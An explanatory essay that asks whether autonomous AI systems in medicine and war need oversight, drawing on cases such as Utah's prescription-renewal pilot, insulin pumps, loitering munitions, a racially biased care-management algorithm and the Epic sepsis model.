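# Do AI Systems That Decide on Their Own in Medicine and War Require Oversight?

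## What counts as an autonomous decision, and what counts as oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in medicine and war now carry out some actions that used to need a doctor's or soldier's approval. Software renews prescriptions, insulin pumps change a patient's dose overnight, and some weapons select what they attack. People often argue that any system making such decisions needs established oversight, so these systems need it. How much this argument proves depends on what "decision" and "oversight" mean, and people use each word for quite different things.

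An autonomous decision is an output that takes effect without a person approving that particular output. If a person must accept the output first, it is decision support. The distinction depends on the person's role rather than the machine's sophistication, so a crude device can make autonomous decisions, while a very capable model that only drafts advice makes none. US military definitions likewise sort weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets rather than by how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.

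The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) objects to the word "decision" here, arguing that machines are not agents, so they execute processes and produce "action-outputs". The objection has some merit, because talk of a machine deciding can distract from the people who built it and set it going. But an output with serious consequences can need supervision whether or not the machine is an agent, so the thin sense of "decision" is enough.

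A clear medical example is the software that Doctronic is testing in Utah. The patient picks a drug from a list of past prescriptions and answers clinical questions. According to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), if the program rates a refill as appropriate, the order goes straight to the pharmacy. The program can also pass a case to a human doctor instead. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 191 medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed.

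The military counterpart is the loitering munition, an armed drone that searches an area and dives onto whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensor readings that count as a target. Israel's Harpy could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters this way in the 1990s. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia's V2U, in use in Ukraine since February 2025, reportedly selects and attacks targets with no operator involved, even where jamming has cut the radio link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 think-tank paper, says both that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone and that Russia is already doing so. The V2U is therefore a probable example of autonomous decision-making, and the Harpy is a safer one to cite.

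### In, on and off the loop

The usual terms describe where a person stands relative to the machine's cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. A person *in the loop* takes part in each decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks possible bleeding on a head scan. The radiologist can accept, ignore or override the mark, and then signs the report. But if the same software moves a suspicious scan up the radiologist's queue by itself, the reordering is an autonomous decision even though the diagnosis is not, and another patient may wait longer because of it. In the military, Anduril's Altius drones can fly a whole mission alone, but Just Security, drawing on a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, reports that an operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack.

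A person *on the loop* watches the system and can override it, but the system does not wait for permission. For example, in automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin. The user still has to initiate mealtime doses and can suspend the automation at any time. In war, supervised weapons are typically used to defend against a barrage. The 2012 text of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, since replaced, allowed them to intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases and vehicles, but not to select people as targets.

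When people are *off the loop*, nobody can intervene once the system is running. A loitering munition beyond radio contact is a clear example. A strict medical equivalent is hard to find, because somebody can usually switch the device off. The insulin pump comes close at night, when the user still has the authority to stop it but is asleep and must wake to an alarm before doing so. People can therefore be on the loop according to a system's manual but off it in practice for several hours a day.

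Systems on the loop and systems off the loop both make autonomous decisions, because nobody approves their output before it takes effect. The Pentagon's 2023 definition likewise covered any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly included weapons that an operator can override, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Other governments may not share this definition, as there is no agreed international one. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. US policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*), although officials and commentators often say it does.

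The human's place in the loop depends on how people use a system as much as on the system itself. The Altius has a human in the loop because its users choose to run it that way. In the first phase of Utah's trial, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and in the next phase the review comes soon after the prescription goes out, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026). The software can go from decision support to autonomous decisions without any change to its code.

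Whether a person approved a machine's action can depend on how specific the approval has to be. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, a person has approved an attack on the formation, but arguably nobody has approved the attack on any particular tank. With the insulin pump, a person likewise sets the target range and the algorithm picks each adjustment.

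For such cases, Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon executes them. Wood thinks having people only in the policy loop can be enough for meaningful human control, which others tie to each individual attack. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out only at night, when enemy tanks are still in the fields but farmers are unlikely to be.

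### What oversight consists of

In its broad sense, oversight means deliberate arrangements for monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the harm it does, before, during or after its decisions. Keeping a weapon away from farmland counts as oversight in this sense, because people arrange it before the system runs. Gaube and colleagues define oversight in more detail as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. Under their definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it.

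The word "deliberate" means that preventing harm by luck doesn't count as oversight. If a nurse happens to notice a wrong dose, but nobody gave the nurse that job or the training for it, the hospital cannot count the episode as oversight. The definition also requires oversight to have a goal but not to achieve it, so oversight can exist and fail. Gaube and colleagues assess effectiveness separately, by how much the activity reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital or an army could therefore meet a bare requirement to oversee autonomous systems by appointing someone to watch, even though this might not reduce the number of deaths.

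The framework divides oversight into layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs, such as when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. *Systemic* oversight deals with patterns across many cases. Senior radiologists or developers might notice that the head-scan software has become less accurate over several months, and then retrain it or restrict its use to certain patients. In *compliance* oversight, regulators and compliance officers enforce law and contracts, and can require retraining or withdraw approval. Information should pass between the layers, so that a radiologist who keeps seeing the same error can report it to people with the power to change the software.

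Gaube and colleagues apply the scheme to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans, but not to weapons. It transfers to weapons fairly easily. For a loitering munition, an operator with a working abort button would provide real-time oversight. Officers and engineers would provide systemic oversight by reviewing past strikes and revising the target profile, and lawyers would provide compliance oversight by checking the weapon and its use against the laws of war. If jamming cuts the radio link, real-time oversight is lost, but the other two kinds can continue.

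Much of the disagreement about oversight arises because people use the word for different activities among these. In case-by-case review, which belongs to the real-time layer, a person checks each output or can veto it before it takes effect. Institutional oversight covers the system as a whole through testing, approval, limits on use, audit and withdrawal. It includes the systemic and compliance layers, as well as work done before deployment. If someone calls for "oversight" without specifying which kind, it is unclear whether a well-audited system with no reviewer already has it.

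Real-time oversight is also demanding. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like a radar operator's task of distinguishing aircraft from noise. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, they also need authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is still possible in the time left. A sleeping insulin pump user has a glucose display and full authority over the pump, but won't notice a problem unless an alarm wakes them. An operator whose drone has flown into jamming may know what is about to go wrong but have no way to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

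When oversight works, it can meet different standards. The least demanding is *handover*, where a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. If the glucose sensor stops sending readings, the user goes back to manual dosing. *Error detection* is harder because the system keeps running without signalling a fault. A user who feels shaky while the display shows a normal reading has to judge which to believe. *Synergy* requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and accept right ones reliably enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who catches every mistake can still fall short by overriding correct outputs.

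For weapons, even handover can be impossible, because a drone that has lost its communications link cannot pass control to anyone. The 2012 US directive dealt with this by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms select no new targets when communications fail. The safe way to fail depends on what the system is for. Holding fire is a reasonable default for a munition, at least from the point of view of bystanders, but an insulin pump that stopped would put its user at risk of ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

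### Medicine and war compared

Automated decisions in medicine and war have been discussed together before. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, asks whether doctors should be able to override a machine's diagnosis. He asks the same about a drone operator who sees a wedding where the drone's software has registered a gathering of terrorists.

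Both fields involve harm that nobody can undo. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) lists surgical robots and autonomous weapons together as high-risk uses in which AI should only support a human's final decision. The people at risk also often have no say in which system is used. An unconscious patient does not choose the software that reads the scan, and nobody beneath a loitering munition agreed to its target profile. Consent is at least possible in some medical settings. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and users must acknowledge this before continuing.

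Hospitals and armies also both automate because people are scarce or too slow. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes automated renewal as a way to address provider shortages and cost. According to CSIS, hitting a target in Ukraine with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, who all depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The shortages that make automation attractive are a problem for anyone who wants a person to review each output, because the people who would do the reviewing are the ones who are scarce.

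Wood cites an argument that methods of control acceptable in war should be at least as acceptable in healthcare, because healthcare is no riskier. This seems too quick, because the two differ in more than risk. Even when both work perfectly, a renewal program helps the patient, while a munition destroys something and may kill someone. Military overseers have to ask whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to everyone else is acceptable. A doctor has to ask whether the treatment is good for this patient, and a control that keeps a weapon within the law could fall well short of ensuring that.

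Medicine also has outside oversight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart regulate insulin systems that other organisations make and prescribe. States, by contrast, review their own weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The contrast is weaker in practice. Utah waived the rules that keep AI from handling prescriptions, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves mostly Utah's own supervision, which under the draft agreement includes monthly reports from the company and the power to end the arrangement at any time.

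Autonomous weapons also face deception more often than medical systems do. People with diabetes have every reason to give the pump accurate information about their meals, because better data means a better dose. Medicine has exceptions, and Semafor mentions the concern that patients struggling with addiction could manipulate the renewal software. But deception is normal in war, where the enemy jams the link, hides its vehicles and learns what the munition's sensors miss. Test-range results therefore predict a weapon's behaviour in use less reliably than a trial with willing patients predicts a pump's.

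## The argument as premises and conclusion

The argument that these systems need oversight has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any system whose autonomous decisions can seriously harm people requires established oversight.
2. Some AI systems in medicine and war make autonomous decisions that can seriously harm people.
3. Therefore, those systems require established oversight.

Premise 1 is a general rule that applies to systems with or without AI. Premise 2 is a factual claim that brings some medical and military systems under the rule. Oversight is "established" if the arrangements exist before anyone relies on the system and particular people have the job of carrying them out.

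### Why the conclusion follows

A deductive argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains, most logicians think that validity depends entirely on an argument's form, which is what remains after letters replace the words for particular things and properties. Here the form is:

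- All A are B.
- Some C are A.
- Therefore, some C are B.

A stands for systems whose autonomous decisions can seriously harm people, B for systems that require established oversight, and C for AI systems in medicine and war.

This form is valid because the same reasoning works for any system that the factual premise covers. An AI-guided loitering munition beyond radio contact is used in war, so it is a C. Its autonomous decisions can seriously harm people, so it is also an A. The general rule makes every A a B, so the munition requires established oversight. It is therefore a C that is also a B, as the conclusion states. The same steps apply to prescription software that renews a drug before any doctor has looked at the case. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the general rule or deny that the system makes autonomous decisions that can seriously harm people.

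Some similar arguments are invalid. The encyclopedia gives the example that all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. It would be the same mistake to argue that because dangerous autonomous systems require oversight and a hospital's payroll software also requires oversight, the payroll software must be a dangerous autonomous system. The premises also don't show that systems that make no autonomous decisions can do without oversight. A program that only advises doctors may need just as much, but showing that would require a different argument.

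A valid argument can have false premises. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but obviously unsound. Someone could likewise write a valid argument against supervising AI systems by starting from the rule that no system needs a person to watch it once it has passed its tests. To choose between the two arguments, we have to find out which rule is true. Even if the general rule about oversight is false, AI systems may still need oversight, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

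The general rule is also close to what people disagree about. A drone manufacturer who thinks a well-tested munition needs no further supervision won't accept the rule, at least if "oversight" includes watching the munition in flight. Simply asserting the rule to the manufacturer would beg the question, so the rule needs some support of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a similar case, in which someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, although the listeners dispute that it is murder.

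### What supports the general rule

The usual argument for requiring oversight starts from the fact that autonomous decisions are sometimes wrong or biased. Its other premises are that people should prevent serious avoidable harm where a workable safeguard exists, and that oversight is such a safeguard. These premises give people a good reason to oversee dangerous systems, but they don't show that oversight is required.

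*A semantics for means-end relations* (Hughes, Kroes and Zwart, 2006) discusses an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright that helps show what is missing. Someone wants to make a hut habitable. It won't become habitable unless they heat it, so they must heat it. If thick insulation would also make the hut habitable, they have a reason to heat it but don't need to. Hughes, Kroes and Zwart call an action a necessary means if the goal won't come about without it, a sufficient means if the action will bring the goal about, and a weakly sufficient means if it may.

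Oversight is usually a weakly sufficient means of preventing harm, because it can exist and still fail. Saying that a system *requires* oversight also implies that nothing else would prevent the harm well enough. This is open to doubt, because engineers can also make a machine safer by limiting what it can physically do, and these limits hold whether or not anyone is watching. Wood gives the examples of an autonomous weapon that carries a single grenade, and so cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one whose range is too short to reach a distant city.

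How much this matters depends on what counts as oversight. Someone had to choose the grenade and check that the weapon could carry nothing bigger. Testing a system and restricting its use are part of institutional oversight, so the grenade limit involves some oversight even though it was meant as an alternative. If oversight means case-by-case review, the claim that nothing else would work is much harder to defend, because the grenade limit protects the building even if no operator approves the strike. The broad meaning makes the general rule easier to accept but less informative, because if every deliberate precaution counts as oversight, the rule forbids little more than releasing a dangerous system without precautions.

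The safeguard must also be workable. Hughes and colleagues point out that an action nobody can perform is not a means to anything. They add that a person might conceivably kill a seagull by bouncing a bullet off a church bell, but nobody would treat this as a realistic method. Similarly, a reviewer who cannot respond before a weapon strikes is no safeguard against that strike, and one who could respond but almost never notices an error is a conceivable safeguard but not a realistic one.

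Most of the claims so far are factual, but the duty comes from the claim that people *should* prevent serious avoidable harm. In the 18th century, David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant 20th-century interpretation was that no moral conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Some scholars think Hume meant something narrower, for example that people cannot first discover right and wrong by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval or disapproval.

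The argument for oversight doesn't depend on who is right about Hume, as long as its moral premise is explicit. Without that premise, a commander could agree that a munition will sometimes hit a tractor and that an easy check would prevent this, and still ask why anyone has a duty to check.

The moral premise needs two qualifications. Armies harm people on purpose, and the laws of war permit some of this, so the duty must be to prevent unjustified harm. The safeguard also shouldn't do more harm than it prevents. If a doctor's review of every renewal stopped a few bad prescriptions but left thousands of people without their blood pressure tablets for a week, it might be better to drop the review. Most people would probably accept the premise with these qualifications, but they would still disagree about which harms are justified and how much delay is too much.

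### Three conclusions of different strength

The conclusion that a system needs "established oversight" could mean any of three things. The weakest is that an institution must oversee the system as a whole. A stronger reading is that a person must also be able to intervene while the system is running. The strongest is that a person must approve every decision before it takes effect.

Each conclusion requires more human involvement at the moment of use than the one before, but meeting a stronger one does not guarantee meeting the weaker ones. For example, an army could require an operator to confirm every strike by a weapon it had never tested.

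Requiring approval of every decision also amounts to prohibiting autonomous decisions, because by definition nobody approves an autonomous decision before it takes effect. Such a prohibition may be justified, but it goes much further than the word "oversight" suggests. Wood similarly criticizes the campaign group Article 36, which called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". Wood describes this standard as a ban in disguise, because no weapon operating off the loop could meet it. Wood also quotes a 2016 Human Rights Watch report as openly arguing that only a ban could guarantee such control.

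This standard also leaves unclear how many approvals it would require. Some weapons split into several warheads with separate targets, and Wood notes that critics could count each warhead as an individual attack. In international law, however, an "attack" can be an operation made up of many strikes.

### How the weak conclusion turns into the strong one

An argument can seem to prove the strong conclusion while supporting only the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines equivocation as exploiting a word or phrase whose meaning changes within an argument. In its example, the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means the point where life stops in the first premise and life's purpose in the second.

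"Oversight" can change its meaning in the same way. Suppose someone argues that dangerous systems clearly need oversight, because no hospital should use an untested drug and no army should use an untested missile. The person then argues that prescribing software and autonomous drones are dangerous systems, so they need oversight, meaning that a human must approve each prescription and each strike.

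The argument looks convincing only because "oversight" means institutional oversight in the premise and approval of every decision in the conclusion. If the word means institutional oversight throughout, the examples of the drug and the missile support the general rule, but the conclusion is only that people must test and audit the software and the drone. If it means approval of every decision throughout, the conclusion is strong, but the examples no longer support the rule, because nobody approves each effect that a drug has in the body or each correction that a missile makes to its course.

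US weapons policy has caused a similar confusion. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though people often report that it requires manual control.

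The directive's more specific requirements covered testing and senior approval. The military had to test a weapon in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and test it again if machine learning or anything else changed how it operated. Three senior officials had to approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three had to approve it before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive this review for "urgent military need".

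Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither this directive nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends the vagueness. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. That flexibility may be sensible for planning military operations, but it means that accepting the phrase doesn't show which of the three conclusions someone has accepted.

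Tougher wording may not solve the problem. In international talks, several states have pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. This wording requires control as well as judgment, but a government could still argue that in some contexts the appropriate control is to choose the time and place of an attack and leave the rest to the weapon.

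Official reassurances can be ambiguous too. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If launching a drone is the critical decision, this could be true of a drone that then finds its own targets. The official also made the much clearer claim that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but this concerns only current systems. Targeting doctrine from April 2026 envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it, and mentions that the military may need completely autonomous systems.

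Equivocation can also make weak oversight sound strong. A company could truthfully tell patients that doctors oversee its prescribing software when the doctors only read a sample of old cases each month. Many patients would reasonably assume that a doctor had checked their prescription.

### Airbags, defibrillators and insulin pumps

The general rule covers *any* system whose autonomous decisions can seriously harm people, so a single counterexample would refute it. Some familiar safety devices are good test cases because they act in life-threatening situations and nobody reviews each action.

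A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a severe impact, too fast for anyone to approve or veto it, and an airbag that waited for approval would be useless. Early models killed some children and small adults in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived. US regulators responded by allowing less forceful airbags, and later required tests with dummies the size of small women and children. Both Europe and the US have institutional oversight. European authorities approve a type of car before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own cars and regulators can force a recall afterwards.

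An implantable defibrillator sits in a patient's chest, monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers an electric shock if it detects a dangerously fast one. It sometimes gives a painful shock by mistake, because a harmless fast rhythm or a damaged wire can produce a similar signal. Regulators review the evidence for the device before doctors can implant it routinely. Doctors then set the heart rate at which it acts, and change the settings if its recordings show that it has misread the patient's heart. Hospital staff can usually suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the device. But when a patient collapses in the street, probably nobody nearby will have a magnet and know how to use it, and waiting for someone who does could be fatal.

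Automated insulin delivery is a less extreme case, because the user is on the loop while awake. But requiring approval for each adjustment would defeat much of its purpose.

The airbag and the defibrillator are counterexamples to the general rule if "oversight" means that a person approves every decision. If it means that a person is able to intervene, the airbag is still a counterexample and the defibrillator nearly is. If the rule requires only institutional oversight, neither device is a counterexample. Both even support the rule, because the deaths from early airbags and the mistaken shocks from defibrillators are the sort of problem that people find and correct by looking at many cases.

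Military equivalents include the anti-missile and active protection systems that Wood mentions, which intercept incoming rockets or missiles. They often have no human in or on the loop, and Wood considers them unobjectionable when used for self-defence. A rule requiring human approval of each interception would prohibit them along with the weapons that worry critics.

A defender could reply that airbags are simple and AI systems are not, but complexity doesn't seem to be enough to support the stronger versions. Wood imagines a thermostat that uses machine learning to estimate how warm its owner feels. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. Wood thinks the owner still controls the thermostat and has just forgotten about the colleague. Even if one rejects this use of "control",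 the sensible remedy would be for the owner to change the settings before the visit. Having someone approve every adjustment would be excessive, even though the thermostat is complex and can do harm.

Predictability is a better reason to treat some AI systems differently. Engineers can reproduce most of the relevant features of a crash in a laboratory, but a munition faces enemies who try to fool it, which makes its test results less reliable. The defender could therefore adopt a narrower rule that requires a person to be able to intervene only when testing cannot show that a system is safe enough without one. The three devices don't refute this rule, but it doesn't apply automatically to every AI system that makes dangerous decisions. Someone has to show, for each system, that the tests are inadequate and that a person would do better.

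Comparing similar cases can also expose a double standard. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) argues that almost every objection to autonomous weapons applies equally to self-driving cars, which people tend to welcome. For instance, self-driving cars and automated medical diagnosis could also malfunction or be hacked, yet few people would stop developing them because of that danger.

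This is a problem for someone who wants to ban only the weapons, but much less of one for the general rule, because a person can consistently require oversight of the weapons, the cars and the diagnostic software. Dombrovszki also plays down a difference between the weapons and the other systems by assuming that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones, where a malfunction would harm only combatants. This assumption is hard to accept, because armies often fight in towns and on farmland where civilians still live.

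### Whether machines make decisions at all

Wood challenges the factual premise by arguing that machines are not agents and only execute processes. If this is right, it seems that no AI system in medicine or war makes autonomous decisions, and the general rule applies to none of them. In Wood's example, a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map sends a weapon to do it. The soldier has made the decision, and each hit on a vehicle is a result of it.

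The argument still works if one replaces the disputed word in both premises. The first premise becomes that any system whose outputs can seriously harm people, without a person approving each output, requires established oversight. The second becomes that some AI systems in medicine and war produce such outputs. The argument has the same form, so it is still valid, and Wood's objection gives no reason to doubt either premise. The soldier approved the mission but not the attack on each vehicle, and Wood agrees that such weapons select and engage targets without human input at the time. Wood claims only that limits set in advance can provide enough control, not that the weapons can go uncontrolled.

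The radar-hunting Harpy, one of the examples, may be too simple to count as AI on some definitions. If it isn't AI, the conclusion about AI systems doesn't cover it, but it still requires oversight under the general rule, which isn't limited to AI.

Wood's objection is more damaging when people defend the general rule by appealing to what real decisions involve. Suppose someone argues that a decision to kill requires a conscience, that machines have none, and that machines which decide to kill must therefore have human supervisors. Here "decide" means weighing reasons as a moral agent does, and Wood denies that machines do this. The factual premise is true only if "decide" means that an output takes effect without approval. An argument that used a different sense in each premise would equivocate on "decide", just as the earlier one did on "oversight".

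A critic of autonomous weapons can avoid this mistake by dropping the claim that the machine decides and objecting instead that nobody decided to kill this particular person. Wood answers that whoever planned the attack made that decision, including the decision to accept some risk of hitting the wrong target. They disagree about how specific a human decision has to be, and calling the machine's output a "process" doesn't resolve that.

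Wood also argues that people can hand over their judgement to software that only makes recommendations. An analyst who accepts every target a program suggests may exercise less judgement than a soldier who plans a mission for an autonomous weapon. If this is right, classifying systems by whether a person approves each output will miss some of the dangerous ones. That wouldn't make the factual premise false, but it would mean that a hospital or an army couldn't resolve the worry about harm just by adding an "accept" button.

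### Three grounds for requiring oversight

People defend the general rule on three main grounds, and each supports a different amount of oversight. The first, already set out, is that autonomous decisions can cause harm and oversight can prevent some of it. This ground favours whatever kind of oversight prevents the most harm. It would support case-by-case review if reviewers caught many of a machine's errors and introduced few of their own, and would count against it if they mostly caused delay or overrode correct outputs.

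The argument from responsibility is that somebody must be answerable when a system kills or injures a person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons is wrong if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do. A low error rate doesn't answer this concern, because even a single wrongful death might leave nobody to blame. But answering it may not require a person to approve each decision, since a commander who chose to launch the weapon, or a company that sold the software, might be able to answer for the result.

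The ground of human judgement is that a person should make some decisions about people, even when a machine would reach the same answer. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that someone who faces a life sentence, or who is refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. On this view, leaving the decision to AI fails to respect them, even if human experts would agree with the outcome. This ground most directly supports the strong conclusion that a person must make or approve the decision. The airbag is also a weaker counterexample to this ground, because an airbag doesn't judge anyone when it inflates.

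It is less clear how far this reason extends to war. Susienka focuses on the duties that doctors, judges and fellow citizens owe to particular people, and treats weapons as a separate case, partly because they often leave no time for a person to take over. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser apply a version of the argument to war, claiming that soldiers must kill for the right reasons. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the rules of war but is unmoved by others' suffering. Dombrovszki replies that a self-driving car may also have to make life-and-death choices, and it can't act for moral reasons either.

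## How medical systems make biased or harmful decisions

The harm argument for oversight rests on the premise that autonomous decisions sometimes hurt people. In medicine, software may predict the wrong thing, be used on patients unlike those in its training data, react to details that shouldn't affect treatment, or rely on false information. The cause matters because a reviewer who looks at one patient at a time could catch some of these errors but would have little chance of catching others.

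### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to predict who needs it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used program actually predicted how much each patient would cost, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

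The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with its inputs and the patients' health records. The program automatically put patients forward for the scheme if they scored above the 97th percentile. Doctors received a prompt to consider the scheme for patients above the 55th percentile, but no prompt for those below it. The software therefore came close to deciding alone for patients with low scores, though it was mostly decision support for the others.

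At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

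The program did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But cost depends on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including difficulty with transport or childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

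Accurate predictions can still produce an unfair result. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 patients and are equally ill. In each group, 60 patients have two conditions or fewer, 25 have three and 15 have four. Each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, where people find it harder to get appointments. The hospital offers extra help to anyone whose care is predicted to cost at least $6,000 a year.

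Patients in group A reach $6,000 with three conditions, so 40 of them qualify. Patients in group B with three conditions cost $4,500 and need a fourth condition to qualify, so only 15 do. Group B therefore gets 15 of the 55 places, or 27%, although every prediction was correct. If the hospital ranked patients by their number of conditions instead, the 30 patients with four conditions would get places first. If it then drew lots for the remaining 25 places among the 50 patients with three conditions, group B would get about half of all the places.

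A more powerful model wouldn't help, because even a perfect predictor of cost would choose the same people. The gap could also grow over time. If the extra help leads to more appointments, the patients who get it will cost more the following year and look even needier.

Changing what the model predicts helps much more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same records, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

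Doctors who used the scores to choose patients corrected only a small part of the gap. A doctor who saw one patient with a low score would have had little reason to suspect the software, but comparing nearly 50,000 patients made the pattern clear. This kind of error supports auditing the whole system, but it is a poor argument for having a person approve each output.

The hospital data are now more than ten years old, and researchers have better ways to find a badly chosen target. *AEquity*, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, can identify the least biased of several possible targets from a sample of 1,024 patients. The check therefore needs little data, but a hospital or manufacturer still has to decide to run it.

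### Patients unlike those in the training data

A model with a sensible target can still fail when the conditions in which it is used differ from those in which it was trained or tested, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a model might learn that fever and fast breathing usually mean a bacterial infection. If a new virus then causes the same signs, the model will misdiagnose many patients even though its code has not changed.

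The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a common medical example. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, built the model to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

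Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan the AUC was only 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

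Distribution shift probably explains only part of this drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh attributes the drop to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

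The sepsis model's target was also flawed, because Epic had partly trained it to predict when doctors would suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research suggesting that the model was responding to tests and treatments doctors had already ordered. Such a model can look accurate in an evaluation while giving doctors little new information.

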